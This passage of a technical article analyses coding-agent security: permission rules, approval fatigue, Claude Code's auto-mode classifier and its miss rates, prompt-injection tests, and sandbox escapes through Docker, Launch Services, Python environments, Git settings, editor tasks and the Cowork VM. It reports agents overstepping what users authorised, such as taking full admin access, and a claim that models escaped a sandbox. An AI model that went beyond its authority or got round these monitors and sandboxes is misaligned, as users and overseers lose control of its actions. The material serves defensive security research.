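An action outside *A*(*P*) produces a prompt. If the user answers by saving a new rule *π*, the set becomes:

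*A*(*P* ∪ {*π*}) = *A*(*P*) ∪ ⟦*π*⟧

How much this adds depends on the rule. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox that usually limits it to the current project and turns off network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Suppose the agent wants to run a short Python script that downloads test data. The developer approves it and, to avoid more prompts, saves a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`. The developer was thinking of one script, but ⟦*π*⟧ now contains every Python program, including those that read credentials, delete the home directory or send files to a stranger. The agent could run any of them without a prompt, even one it wrote after reading planted text.

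The formula leaves out deny rules, which would remove some actions from the set but help little against an interpreter. In Claude Code, for example, a rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands that Claude Code recognizes, but not a Python program that opens the file itself.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a Bash allow rule by hand. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had one with hardly any limits. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

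OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a "sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its protections turned off.

### Approval fatigue

Users write broad rules partly because harnesses show permission prompts so often. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all of them. The approval rate was 93% in an earlier count from March 2026.

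A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. That difference is some evidence of carelessness, but people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a harmless command. A better test is to show people a dangerous command and count how many stop it.

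Anthropic ran this test with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Once in each session, which took place in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

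| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because the code was not theirs and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. The vendor changed only the prompt, so the command may also have been unrelated to the agent's work. That should have made it easier for an attentive reader to spot, but a developer absorbed in a real project might notice different things. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands and doesn't report how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have blocked, so a reviewer that refused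 everything would have scored 100%. But even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch far fewer than the classifier.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

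### How auto mode decides

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions make it the default for every plan. In auto mode, Claude Code first applies permission rules, ignoring broad ones such as the rule for `python`. It then allows most file reading and most edits inside the working directory. The classifier reviews only the remaining actions, mainly shell commands, network requests and calls to outside tools.

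The classifier compares each action with a list of categories of dangerous actions and with what the user asked for. An Anthropic employee once asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode blocked the change because the role went far beyond the request.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains both omissions. An agent trying to finish a task can produce persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved an action earlier, and a classifier that read them might accept them. Tool results are left out because planted text usually enters through them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's secrets to a web address for "validation",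 the classifier receives the call that would send the secrets, which the user never asked for, but not the file.

Withholding tool results from the classifier also removes useful facts. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the number in a search or made it up. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to judge. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

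According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier in newer versions also receives the content of CLAUDE.md and, before a command that might discard uncommitted work, information about whether there is any. A repository can include a CLAUDE.md file, so a stranger's text may be able to reach the classifier this way.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for Codex. Its documentation, *Auto-review*, describes a reviewer that receives the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. This access lets it check where a job number came from, but also lets planted text reach it directly. It also has much less to review, because it considers only actions that need to leave the sandbox or otherwise require approval. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions,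 of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer handled the other 720 and denied seven.

Claude Code applies its classifier at three points when an agent hands work to a subagent. The classifier first reviews the task and blocks it if it looks suspicious. This check happens before the subagent starts because, inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a message from the user and so seems authorized. The classifier then reviews the subagent's actions as usual. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report, because something it read may have misled the subagent. A suspicious report still reaches the main agent, with a warning attached.

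When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. During an unattended run, there is usually nobody to ask, so the action stays blocked and Claude carries on with the rest of its work.

### What the classifier gets wrong

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. The first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second stage runs only if the first stage's verdict is to block, and it reasons through the same material before answering. Anthropic measured both stages in March 2026.

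| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn a block, so it reduces false alarms but lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users would return to the mode with no checks if the tool stopped one harmless call in twelve.

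The 17% figure is the most informative, because it comes from real cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee had authorized. But it covers only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now uses Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rate may differ. OpenAI reports that its reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but those cases were synthetic, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

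In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something too weak as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed its benefits.

The classifier also has to work out the user's restrictions from the conversation each time. If the user says "don't push", it will block pushes that it would otherwise allow. But when Claude Code summarizes a long conversation to shorten it, the summary may leave out that instruction, and the restriction is then lost. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

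Attackers can deliberately search for the classifier's mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

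### The Trajectory Labs test

Auto mode's second defense, against prompt injection, is a separate detector that scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if something looks like planted instructions. For an attack to succeed, Claude must follow the instructions despite any warning, and the classifier must allow the resulting tool call.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the whole system. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model, using versions of Claude Code and Codex from July 2026. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

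| Harness and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, permission prompts off | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

These results are better evidence about the Claude models than about auto mode, because attacks on those models almost never worked even with approval prompts turned off. The classifier and the detector therefore had very little to stop. In Codex, automatic review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

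Trajectory Labs had used Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results, to tune the attacks, so the tested models faced attacks that nobody had adapted to them. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the current model and mode, so zero successes in this test doesn't mean that the risk is zero. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks in August on Opus 5 in auto mode that each succeeded in three or four of five runs. Those samples are tiny, but they show that an attack tailored to auto mode can succeed.

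The comparison with Codex has limits too. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, so the test excluded the protections in each vendor's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer after the test. Trębacz and colleagues had already warned in April that testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and said they didn't expect a system of this type to provide guarantees.

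### When a person should still decide

Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The study in which people caught so little measured how they answered a stream of routine prompts. An engineer who is responsible for a database and has to approve one change to it is in a very different position, and may know that another team depends on a table or that a deletion which looks reversible isn't. The classifier can't use such facts if they never appeared in the user's messages or the tool calls. In its March post, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

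Asking less often would help people pay attention, but not enough by itself, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. A useful approval step probably also needs a person who knows the system and has time to review the request, and a prompt that shows what will change. In Claude Code, ask rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, so users can leave routine work to the classifier and require a person's approval for particular commands, such as deployments.

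Even a careful reader can judge only what the prompt shows. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) tested a case in which the user had approved one exact Git commit command. The repository had a hook that added all changed files to every commit. In nine of 20 runs, the commit included an edit that the user had not meant to include. There was no attacker, and the command that ran was the one the user had approved. Wang built the repository to make this possible, so this rate doesn't predict how often it happens elsewhere. But many projects use such hooks, and a prompt that shows only the command doesn't reveal them.

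Wang also built a defense that ties each approval to details such as the agent, session, tool, arguments and expiry time. It stopped every tested case of a different agent or session reusing an approval. In the Git case, it changed the outcome of only one run in 20, because the command matched the approval exactly and only its effects differed. For high-stakes work, the reviewer therefore needs to see the effects, such as a list of the files that a commit will contain.

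### Answering a prompt and changing the rules

People can't answer every prompt during a long or unattended session, so coding agents let a security plugin, a team's approval service or an app on the user's phone answer for them. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) argues that this delegation can hand over more power than the user intended, because whoever answers a prompt about one call may also be able to change the policy for how the harness treats all later calls.

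Anthropic documents that a hook's answer can't override a deny rule. It makes an exception for mods, which are add-ons that can approve or block calls. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule forbids if the machine has no managed settings and the session has no company or team login. A user who installs a mod has at least chosen to give it that power. Fei and colleagues found a less visible problem in Claude Code, where a party trusted only to answer prompts could also change the rules for later calls. The latest release they tested still had the flaw.

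They define safety over a whole run. Let *M*(*R*) be the set of actions denied under the rules *R*, with *R*₀ the rules at the start and *R*ₜ the rules after *t* answers. A harness is safe if, at every point:

*M*(*R*ₜ) ⊇ *M*(*R*₀)

One test of a harness is whether it keeps denying, throughout a session, whatever its rules denied at the start. A harness can check every call against its current rules and still fail this test, because an answer to an approval prompt may have weakened the rules since then.

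The next question is which changes a harness can accept from someone who is only supposed to answer prompts. If it keeps no record of who wrote each rule, it can accept an update *u* only if:

*M*(*u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*R*)

The update must not allow anything that is currently denied. The harness can't distinguish rules the user wrote from rules a plugin added, so it has to protect every restriction. This is safe but awkward, since a plugin that adds a temporary restriction can't remove it afterward.

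A record of authorship solves that problem. Let *M*(*c*, *R*) be the actions denied by the rules that party *c* wrote. The harness can then accept an update from one party if, for every other party *c*:

*M*(*c*, *u*(*R*)) ⊇ *M*(*c*, *R*)

Each party can now lift its own restrictions but nobody else's. A simple way to enforce this is to let each party delete or replace only the rules that carry its own label. Fei and colleagues prove that both bounds are tight, meaning no safe harness with the same information could accept more.

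The second condition protects each party's rules separately because a looser version would let a plugin remove the user's restrictions. Suppose the harness allowed any deletion that left the overall set of denied actions unchanged, and also let a plugin remove restrictions that only its own rules imposed. A plugin could then copy one of the user's deny rules, delete the original, and delete the copy. The harness would allow the first deletion because the copy still denied the same actions, and the second because only the plugin's own rule now imposed the restriction.

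The denied set also has to include everything the sandbox blocks, because some sandboxes take their limits from the same rules. A new allow rule may have no effect on the permission check, because a deny rule still overrides it, but may open a network address that the sandbox had blocked. Every command can then reach that address, so knowing who wrote the rule doesn't help.

### Results across ten systems

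Fei and colleagues used the bounds to predict whether 13 permission designs in ten agent systems would preserve the user's restrictions. All the predictions were correct, including five written down before running the software. They ran nine of the designs and checked the other four against source code or a model of the policy. Five designs were safe, seven were unsafe, and the remaining one, in Codex, had a safe permission check but an unsafe sandbox.

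These counts don't show how common the problem is, since the researchers selected designs in which someone other than the user could affect later decisions. They excluded five coding agents, including Cline and Continue, because only the user can answer their prompts.

Four of the designs save an "always allow" answer as a permission rule, and the order of precedence then matters a great deal.

| Harness | Which rule wins | Can a saved answer override a deny rule? |
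|---|---|---|
| Copilot agent in VS Code | Deny rules come first | No |
| Codex | The strictest match | No, but it can let commands leave the sandbox |
| opencode | The last match | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | The highest priority | Yes, if the deny rule has a lower priority |

The opencode and Gemini CLI harnesses broaden an approval when they save it, so approving one command can allow a whole family of commands. This can happen even when the user gives the approval and nobody has bad intentions. Saving approvals is safe for the permission check if no saved approval outranks a deny rule, or if each one covers only the exact call the user approved.

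The proposed fix is a single check at the step where the harness applies and saves changes from any answer. It rejects any change that would reduce what either the permission check or the sandbox denies. It also rejects the whole answer containing that change, because applying only part of it would mean following an answer that nobody gave. When the researchers added the check to Claude Code, the user's restrictions stayed in place in every attack they tried. In 20,000 simulated runs, the check preserved every restriction, while a narrower check that protected only deny rules lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs.

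The repair would inconvenience few people. Of 2,227 plugins from Anthropic's marketplace, 253 had a hook that could answer prompts. Only two of those sent rule changes with their answers, and both would keep working. Until Anthropic adopts such a check, users can put their deny rules in managed settings or in a settings file they name when starting Claude Code, because no answer to a prompt can change either one.

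### Rules that the agent requests

The repair protects against actions the user has denied. It protects much less against actions that would have triggered a prompt, because those were never in the denied set. Fei and colleagues offer a stricter version in which answering a prompt can't permanently replace it with automatic approval, but users must still be able to save rules, and they can make bad choices.

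In October 2026, Yang and colleagues found that text planted in a repository can lead an agent on a routine task to request a saved permission rule far broader than the task needs. They tested 25 cases on each of four combinations of harness and model, two with Codex and two with Claude Code. The agent requested a rule that would support the attacker's goal in 58 of the 100 cases, and never did so in the unmodified projects.

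The experiment then assumed that the user had approved the rule, and the attacker achieved the goal without another prompt in 47 of the 58 cases. It is unknown how often real users would approve such a rule. The 97% approval rate gives little reason to expect them to refuse, but it covers mostly harmless requests, and the testers in Anthropic's study judged single commands rather than rules.

In 33 of the 47 successful attacks, the harmful action matched the saved rule that the agent had obtained. In the other 14, the agent reached the goal by means it already had. The defense's strongest result was with Claude Sonnet 5, where the attack succeeded in three of nine eligible cases and never used the new rule. Narrower rules would therefore have prevented some of these attacks, but not all.

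A harness can make the user's choice easier by showing what a rule would allow beyond the command at hand. For example, it could describe "Always allow `python`" as "allow any program to read your files and use the network", which makes the seriousness of the decision clearer. OpenAI advises users to save precise rules, such as one for a project's test command, and warns that broad ones often "erase the very boundary" that its reviewer is supposed to guard. Harnesses could also make saved rules expire with the task, as Claude Code's file-edit permissions already do at the end of a session. Users would then see more prompts, and frequent prompts are what led many of them to write broad rules.

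## Sandboxes and the programs outside them

Permission rules and approvals fail when a person or program misjudges what a command will do. A sandbox should still limit the damage, because the operating system enforces the limits regardless of what the command does. But these limits apply only to the agent's own processes, and many other programs on a developer's computer use the same files.

### What a sandbox restricts

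To open a file or contact a server, a program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel normally grants the request if the user's account has the right permissions, but a sandbox makes it refuse some of these requests. Agent sandboxes usually restrict which files a process can read or write, which network addresses it can reach, which other processes it can start or control, and which local services it can use. A local service is a program already running on the machine that does work for other programs on request.

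According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project, and it blocks network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% because the agent can work freely within these limits. The network block also protects readable files, since a command that reads a password has no direct way to send it to a stranger. A developer who turns on network access to install a package therefore weakens that protection for every readable file.

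This kind of sandbox is a process-level profile, a set of rules the kernel applies to one program and any programs it starts. On macOS, most coding agents use Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing engine. Lisichkin (2026) stresses in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that such a profile is only a filter. The agent still runs on the developer's machine and uses the same kernel as everything else there.

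A container gives a process its own view of the file system and of other processes, but it normally shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let the process escape. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* describes a recent Linux flaw that attackers might be able to reach from some containers. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, it uses a container with gVisor, a layer that handles most of the container's kernel requests itself. A virtual machine (VM) runs its own kernel, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that separates the VM from its host, or exploit something the VM and host share.

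| Isolation | Kernel | What can still connect it to the host | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-level profile | The host's | Every file and service the profile allows | Writing rules for a complicated operating system |
| Container | Usually the host's | Shared folders and connections to local services | Installing the developer's tools inside it |
| VM on the same computer | Its own | Shared folders and control channels | Slower start, and the host's security software can't see inside |
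| Disposable cloud machine | On another computer | Files and requests that an app passes between them | No direct access to local programs or private networks |

### How an agent can obey its sandbox and still reach the host

In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security published seven ways around the protections of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Two of them, described earlier, involved Codex's Git allowlist and Cursor's hooks. In almost every case, the agent wrote something its rules permitted and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it, so the agent didn't need to break the sandbox.

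The researchers divide a sandbox's boundary into three layers. Direct execution covers what the agent's own processes can do, permitted writes are the files it can create or change, and host trust is what programs outside the sandbox do with those files. In the test repair, the sandbox covers the first two layers by confining the test run and preventing writes outside the project. But the developer's editor is also open outside the sandbox, running with the developer's full access. It scans the project for Python installations, uses Git to check what has changed and loads the project's build tasks. The programmers who designed these features assumed that the developer or a colleague had written the project's settings.

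Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But the vendors confirmed much of what it found. Cursor released fixes, and OpenAI agreed that its agent should not have been able to write outside the project. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid, though its Gemini CLI team did not consider a third finding to be a bug.

Sandboxes also have ordinary bugs. Cursor's sandbox let each command write to the directory it ran in, and the agent could choose that directory. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-50548*, an agent could name a sensitive location outside the project and overwrite the helper program that enforced the sandbox. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0, which The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) dates to April 2. The fix restored the intended boundary.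 Most of Pillar's cases are harder to repair because the agent stayed within the intended boundary and programs outside it caused the failure.

### Services that do the agent's work

The designers of Antigravity's macOS sandbox profile assumed they could list every dangerous request. The profile allowed everything except the particular operations it blocked. It allowed contact with Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications. Launch Services starts applications outside the sandbox, so they don't inherit the agent's limits.

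To prevent this, macOS tags files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to run a tagged program. But some file systems can't store the tag. Apple tightened its rules in 2023 after a researcher used that gap to escape a sandbox. Lisichkin found that Antigravity's profile still allowed enough operations to get around the new rules, so planted text could lead the agent to create an untagged application and have Launch Services open it with the user's full access.

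The attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode (on by default), turned on the separate terminal sandbox, and let commands run without approval. Lisichkin points out that people may turn on the sandbox so they can stop worrying about each command. Google considered the flaw hard to exploit and had not patched it as of July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

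Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI use the safer kind of profile, which blocks everything and then allows what the agent needs. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) got past all three through Docker Desktop, a popular program for running containers. Docker's background service has much more power than the agent and can give a container access to the user's home directory. With network access on, the sandboxes let the agent contact this service, so the agent could request a container with special privileges and use it to read and change files throughout the home directory.

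The sandbox profiles limited what the agent's own processes could do, and their designers assumed that this was enough. But Docker's service, which ran outside the sandbox, acted as a confused deputy and made the changes for the agent, so the sandbox did not block them.

The three vendors responded differently to nearly identical reports. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0.0, and NVD's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) lists its severity as 7.7 (high). OpenAI paid for the report but classified it as informational, because its current permission system blocks each connection to a service like Docker's unless the user specifically allows it. Gemini CLI's team replied that its documentation already described the risk. Pillar's summary of the series lists the issue as fixed, but only Cursor released a fix in response.

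### Files that run later

Many Python projects have a virtual environment, a folder containing the project's packages and its own copy of, or link to, the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor includes an extension that searches for these environments when a project opens and runs each one's interpreter, outside the sandbox, to find out its Python version. In *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, Lisichkin (2026) had a sandboxed agent replace the interpreter with another program, which the extension then ran with the user's full access. The sandbox allowed the replacement because it treated everything in the project as inert data.

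The extension recognizes an environment by the files inside it, so protecting folders with the usual environment names would not have solved this. Lisichkin confirmed this with folders whose names had nothing to do with Python. The planted program in each folder recorded which process had started it, and each time it was Cursor's extension process. Lisichkin suggests either turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from creating and changing the files that make up an environment. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026).

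Cursor's protection of Git had a similar weakness. Git's settings can specify a helper program that reports which files have changed. Without one, Git has to search the entire project to find changes, which can be very slow when the project has millions of files, as GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) explains. Because these settings can make Git run a program, Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to the file where Git normally stores them.

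But Git can also keep a repository's settings somewhere else. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) had the agent create a repository that used this option, so the sandbox's rule no longer matched. Cursor's Git extension noticed the new repository and ran a status check on it outside the sandbox. Git then started the helper the agent had specified. The user didn't have to approve anything, because the check was normal behavior for the editor.

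Cohen proposes that the sandbox find Git's settings the way Git does, instead of looking for one path, and that the extension run helpers from an agent-created repository only after the user confirms it. Cursor patched the flaw in version 3.0.0.

The same Git setting has caused security problems in other products. According to the security vendor grith, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight ways to run code through it in seven coding agents in September 2026, and four were still unpatched at the time. In a test of one malicious repository, Git's standard configuration and a widely cited protection from 2022 both let the attack through. Turning off the helper for each command, as Claude Code does, stopped it.

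The last of the five cases involves tasks, such as building a program, that Antigravity can run automatically when someone opens a project's folder. The editor inherits this feature from VS Code. Antigravity's file-writing tools blocked changes to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the file that defines tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, showed that planted text could lead the agent to add a task and turn on automatic running. When the user next opened the project, the editor ran the task outside Secure Mode with the user's full access. The planted text also made the agent ask the user to restart Antigravity, which few people would find suspicious.

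Google again judged the flaw hard to exploit and left it unpatched. Adding the task file to the list would stop this attack, but Lisichkin expects that another forgotten file would then work just as well. Letting the agent write only to listed files would be safer, but the editor would still trust those files. Lisichkin therefore wants the editor to stop automatically running settings that an agent has written.

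### Virtual machines and SharedRoot

Lisichkin argues that a sandbox sharing the host's kernel is the wrong design for agents, but none of the five attacks needed a kernel flaw. A VM would have stopped the attacks through Launch Services and Docker if it had no connection to those services on the host. The other three would still have worked if the VM shared the project folder, because the developer's editor would have opened the files the agent left there.

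A VM can also share more than its users expect. Many users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic ran the agent in a Linux VM on the user's computer to provide a boundary that didn't depend on their approvals. According to Anthropic, the original design gave the VM access only to the folder the user had selected and to Claude's settings folder, and kept credentials on the host.

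In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI got past this boundary on a Mac with an attack they named SharedRoot. They connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without triggering a permission prompt. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the VM had a writable connection to the host's file system, which only root, the VM's most powerful account, was supposed to use. The agent exploited a flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to become root and could then reach everything the Mac's user could, including login keys and cloud credentials.

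The restriction to one folder existed only inside the VM, so once the agent became root there, it could bypass the restriction without defeating the hypervisor. If the host had shared only the selected folder, becoming root would not have exposed the rest of the user's files. The Docker attack exploited a similar arrangement, since Docker Desktop on a Mac runs its containers in a VM that has access to the user's home directory. In both cases, the VM had its own kernel, but the host shared too many files with it.

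Accomplish AI estimated that SharedRoot had exposed about 500,000 Mac users. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, found no confirmed attacks outside the researchers' own test and notes that the attack required several conditions, including a vulnerable kernel in the VM. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a direct fix. Cowork now runs in the cloud by default, which avoids this attack, but The Next Web reported that people who kept running it locally remained exposed unless they hardened their own set-up. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, local sessions are available only on existing desktop installations and, on individual plans, only for tasks that users started on the device before October 6, 2026.

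Practical problems had already led Anthropic to move parts of Cowork out of the VM. The agent loop first ran inside it, so if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop to the host. It also moved local MCP servers, some of which need databases or other programs there. Anthropic thinks moving the loop adds minimal security risk, because the VM still confines the code that Claude runs. But in local sessions, protection against harmful file edits and web requests by the agent itself now depends on permission checks in the application.

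Two other reports describe attacks on Cowork that rely less on misleading the agent. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Armadin ran commands as root in the Windows version's VM and removed its network limits. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-7574* covers older Mac versions that started the VM from a disk image without checking whether someone had altered it. Both attacks require an attacker who can already run code on the user's computer, so Anthropic declined to treat Armadin's findings as a security issue. Its reasoning is fair, because such an attacker can usually read the user's files anyway. But the attacker could still use the VM to hide, since a company's security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside it.

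OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web.

### What the remedies would break

Profiles should block everything by default. A profile that did this and then allowed only what the agent needed would have closed Antigravity's route through Launch Services. Blocking by default is also safer when the operating system gains a feature that nobody has considered. But these profiles take time to get right, because a program may hang for no obvious reason if the profile leaves out a service it needs. Debuggers can fail because they have to control another process. If the profile also blocks the network, the agent can't install packages or download test data without the user's help.

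Blocking access to privileged local services would have stopped the Docker attack, but it would also prevent the agent from building container images or running tests that start a temporary database in a container. Both are common in software development. A harness could instead give the agent a separate container service that can't reach the user's files. The agent could then still do most of this work, but the developer would have to maintain a second service and couldn't easily use containers already running on the host.

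Making automation files read-only would have stopped the Python, Git and task attacks if the harness had identified every one. It would have to recognize these files the same way the programs that read them do, and cover files that don't exist yet. The agent would then need the user's approval to set up a Python environment, define a build task or configure a new Git repository. Cowork can also share a whole folder as read-only, which is simpler but suits only tasks such as answering questions about the code.

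Some files have to remain writable because the agent's job is to edit them. These include tests and build scripts, which developers normally run on their own machines after the agent has finished. Read-only settings prevent the agent's changes from running automatically, but they don't make it safe to run code that nobody has reviewed.

Tools could also record whether the user, the repository or the agent created a file, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. An editor could then run the user's tasks as usual but ask before running one that the agent wrote. The Antigravity attack shows that a tag can fail if an attacker can create files in a place that doesn't support it. Git doesn't store such tags either, so a colleague who downloaded the project wouldn't get the record. Agents also now write much of the code in many projects, so asking about every file they touch would produce more prompts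 than people would read. The record would be most useful for the few kinds of file that can start programs without anyone asking. Even then, an environment or task that the agent set up during an unattended run wouldn't work until the user returned to approve it.

Cohen and colleagues also want the programs outside the sandbox to run project-controlled helpers under the same limits as the agent where possible, and to stop running them automatically during a search. This addresses the host trust that the Python, Git and task attacks exploited, without requiring the harness to predict what the agent will write. If the Python extension stopped running interpreters automatically, developers would have to select an environment by hand when they opened a project. Turning off Git's helper during automatic checks would slow those checks in very large repositories, but developers would hardly notice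 in small projects.

Disposable machines give the developer's own computer the strongest protection. Each cloud session in Cowork runs in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic destroys afterward, and a proxy outside the sandbox controls its network traffic. By default, Anthropic blocks these sessions from private networks, and local MCP servers don't run in them, so the agent couldn't test a change against a company's internal database. Anthropic's servers also process any local files the agent opens, which some companies may not allow.

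The agent's work still has to reach the user. Cowork can change files in connected folders through its desktop app, and cloud coding agents typically deliver their changes as a branch. If a developer opens that branch in an ordinary editor, a planted task or altered test can run on the developer's own computer, which the disposable machine was supposed to protect. Developers should review the branch as they would a stranger's code and run its tests in another disposable machine before opening it on their own computer.

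## Credentials, browser sessions and connected services

A disposable machine protects the developer's own computer, but much of what an agent can damage is in code repositories, cloud accounts, mailboxes and chat services. These services decide what to allow by checking the credential that comes with each request. An agent with a valid credential can use it even from inside a strict sandbox, as long as the sandbox lets it contact the service.

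### How a harness comes to hold a user's accounts

Developers supply some credentials on purpose, such as the API key that pays for the model or the login that connects an MCP server to GitHub. Others are already on the machine. Command-line tools for cloud services usually save a login after the first use, and programs running under the developer's account can often use that login too. Guidance from Defra, Britain's environment department, describes a local MCP server for Microsoft's Azure DevOps that signs in with credentials stored on the user's machine. Cohen and colleagues point out that coding agents run where login keys, cloud tokens, browser sessions and the right to publish software packages are often close together. Personal agents also use messaging accounts. An OpenClaw user can link WhatsApp to give the agent orders from a phone, and the agent can then send messages from that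 account.

Most of these are bearer credentials, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. When GitHub receives a request with a developer's token, it checks that the token is valid and that its permissions cover the request. GitHub doesn't receive the conversation that led to the request, so it can't tell whether the request was prompted by the developer's instructions or by a stranger's bug report.

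### A public issue and a private repository

Suppose a developer has a public repository called `site` and a private one called `payroll`, and gives the agent one token that covers both. The developer asks the agent to fix the open issues in `site`. A stranger wrote one of those issues and planted text in it that leads the agent to include details of `payroll` in its pull request.

| Request to GitHub | Permission required | Does the token include it? | Does the task need it? |
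|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue in `site` | Read `site` | Yes | Yes |
| Read files in `payroll` | Read `payroll` | Yes | No |
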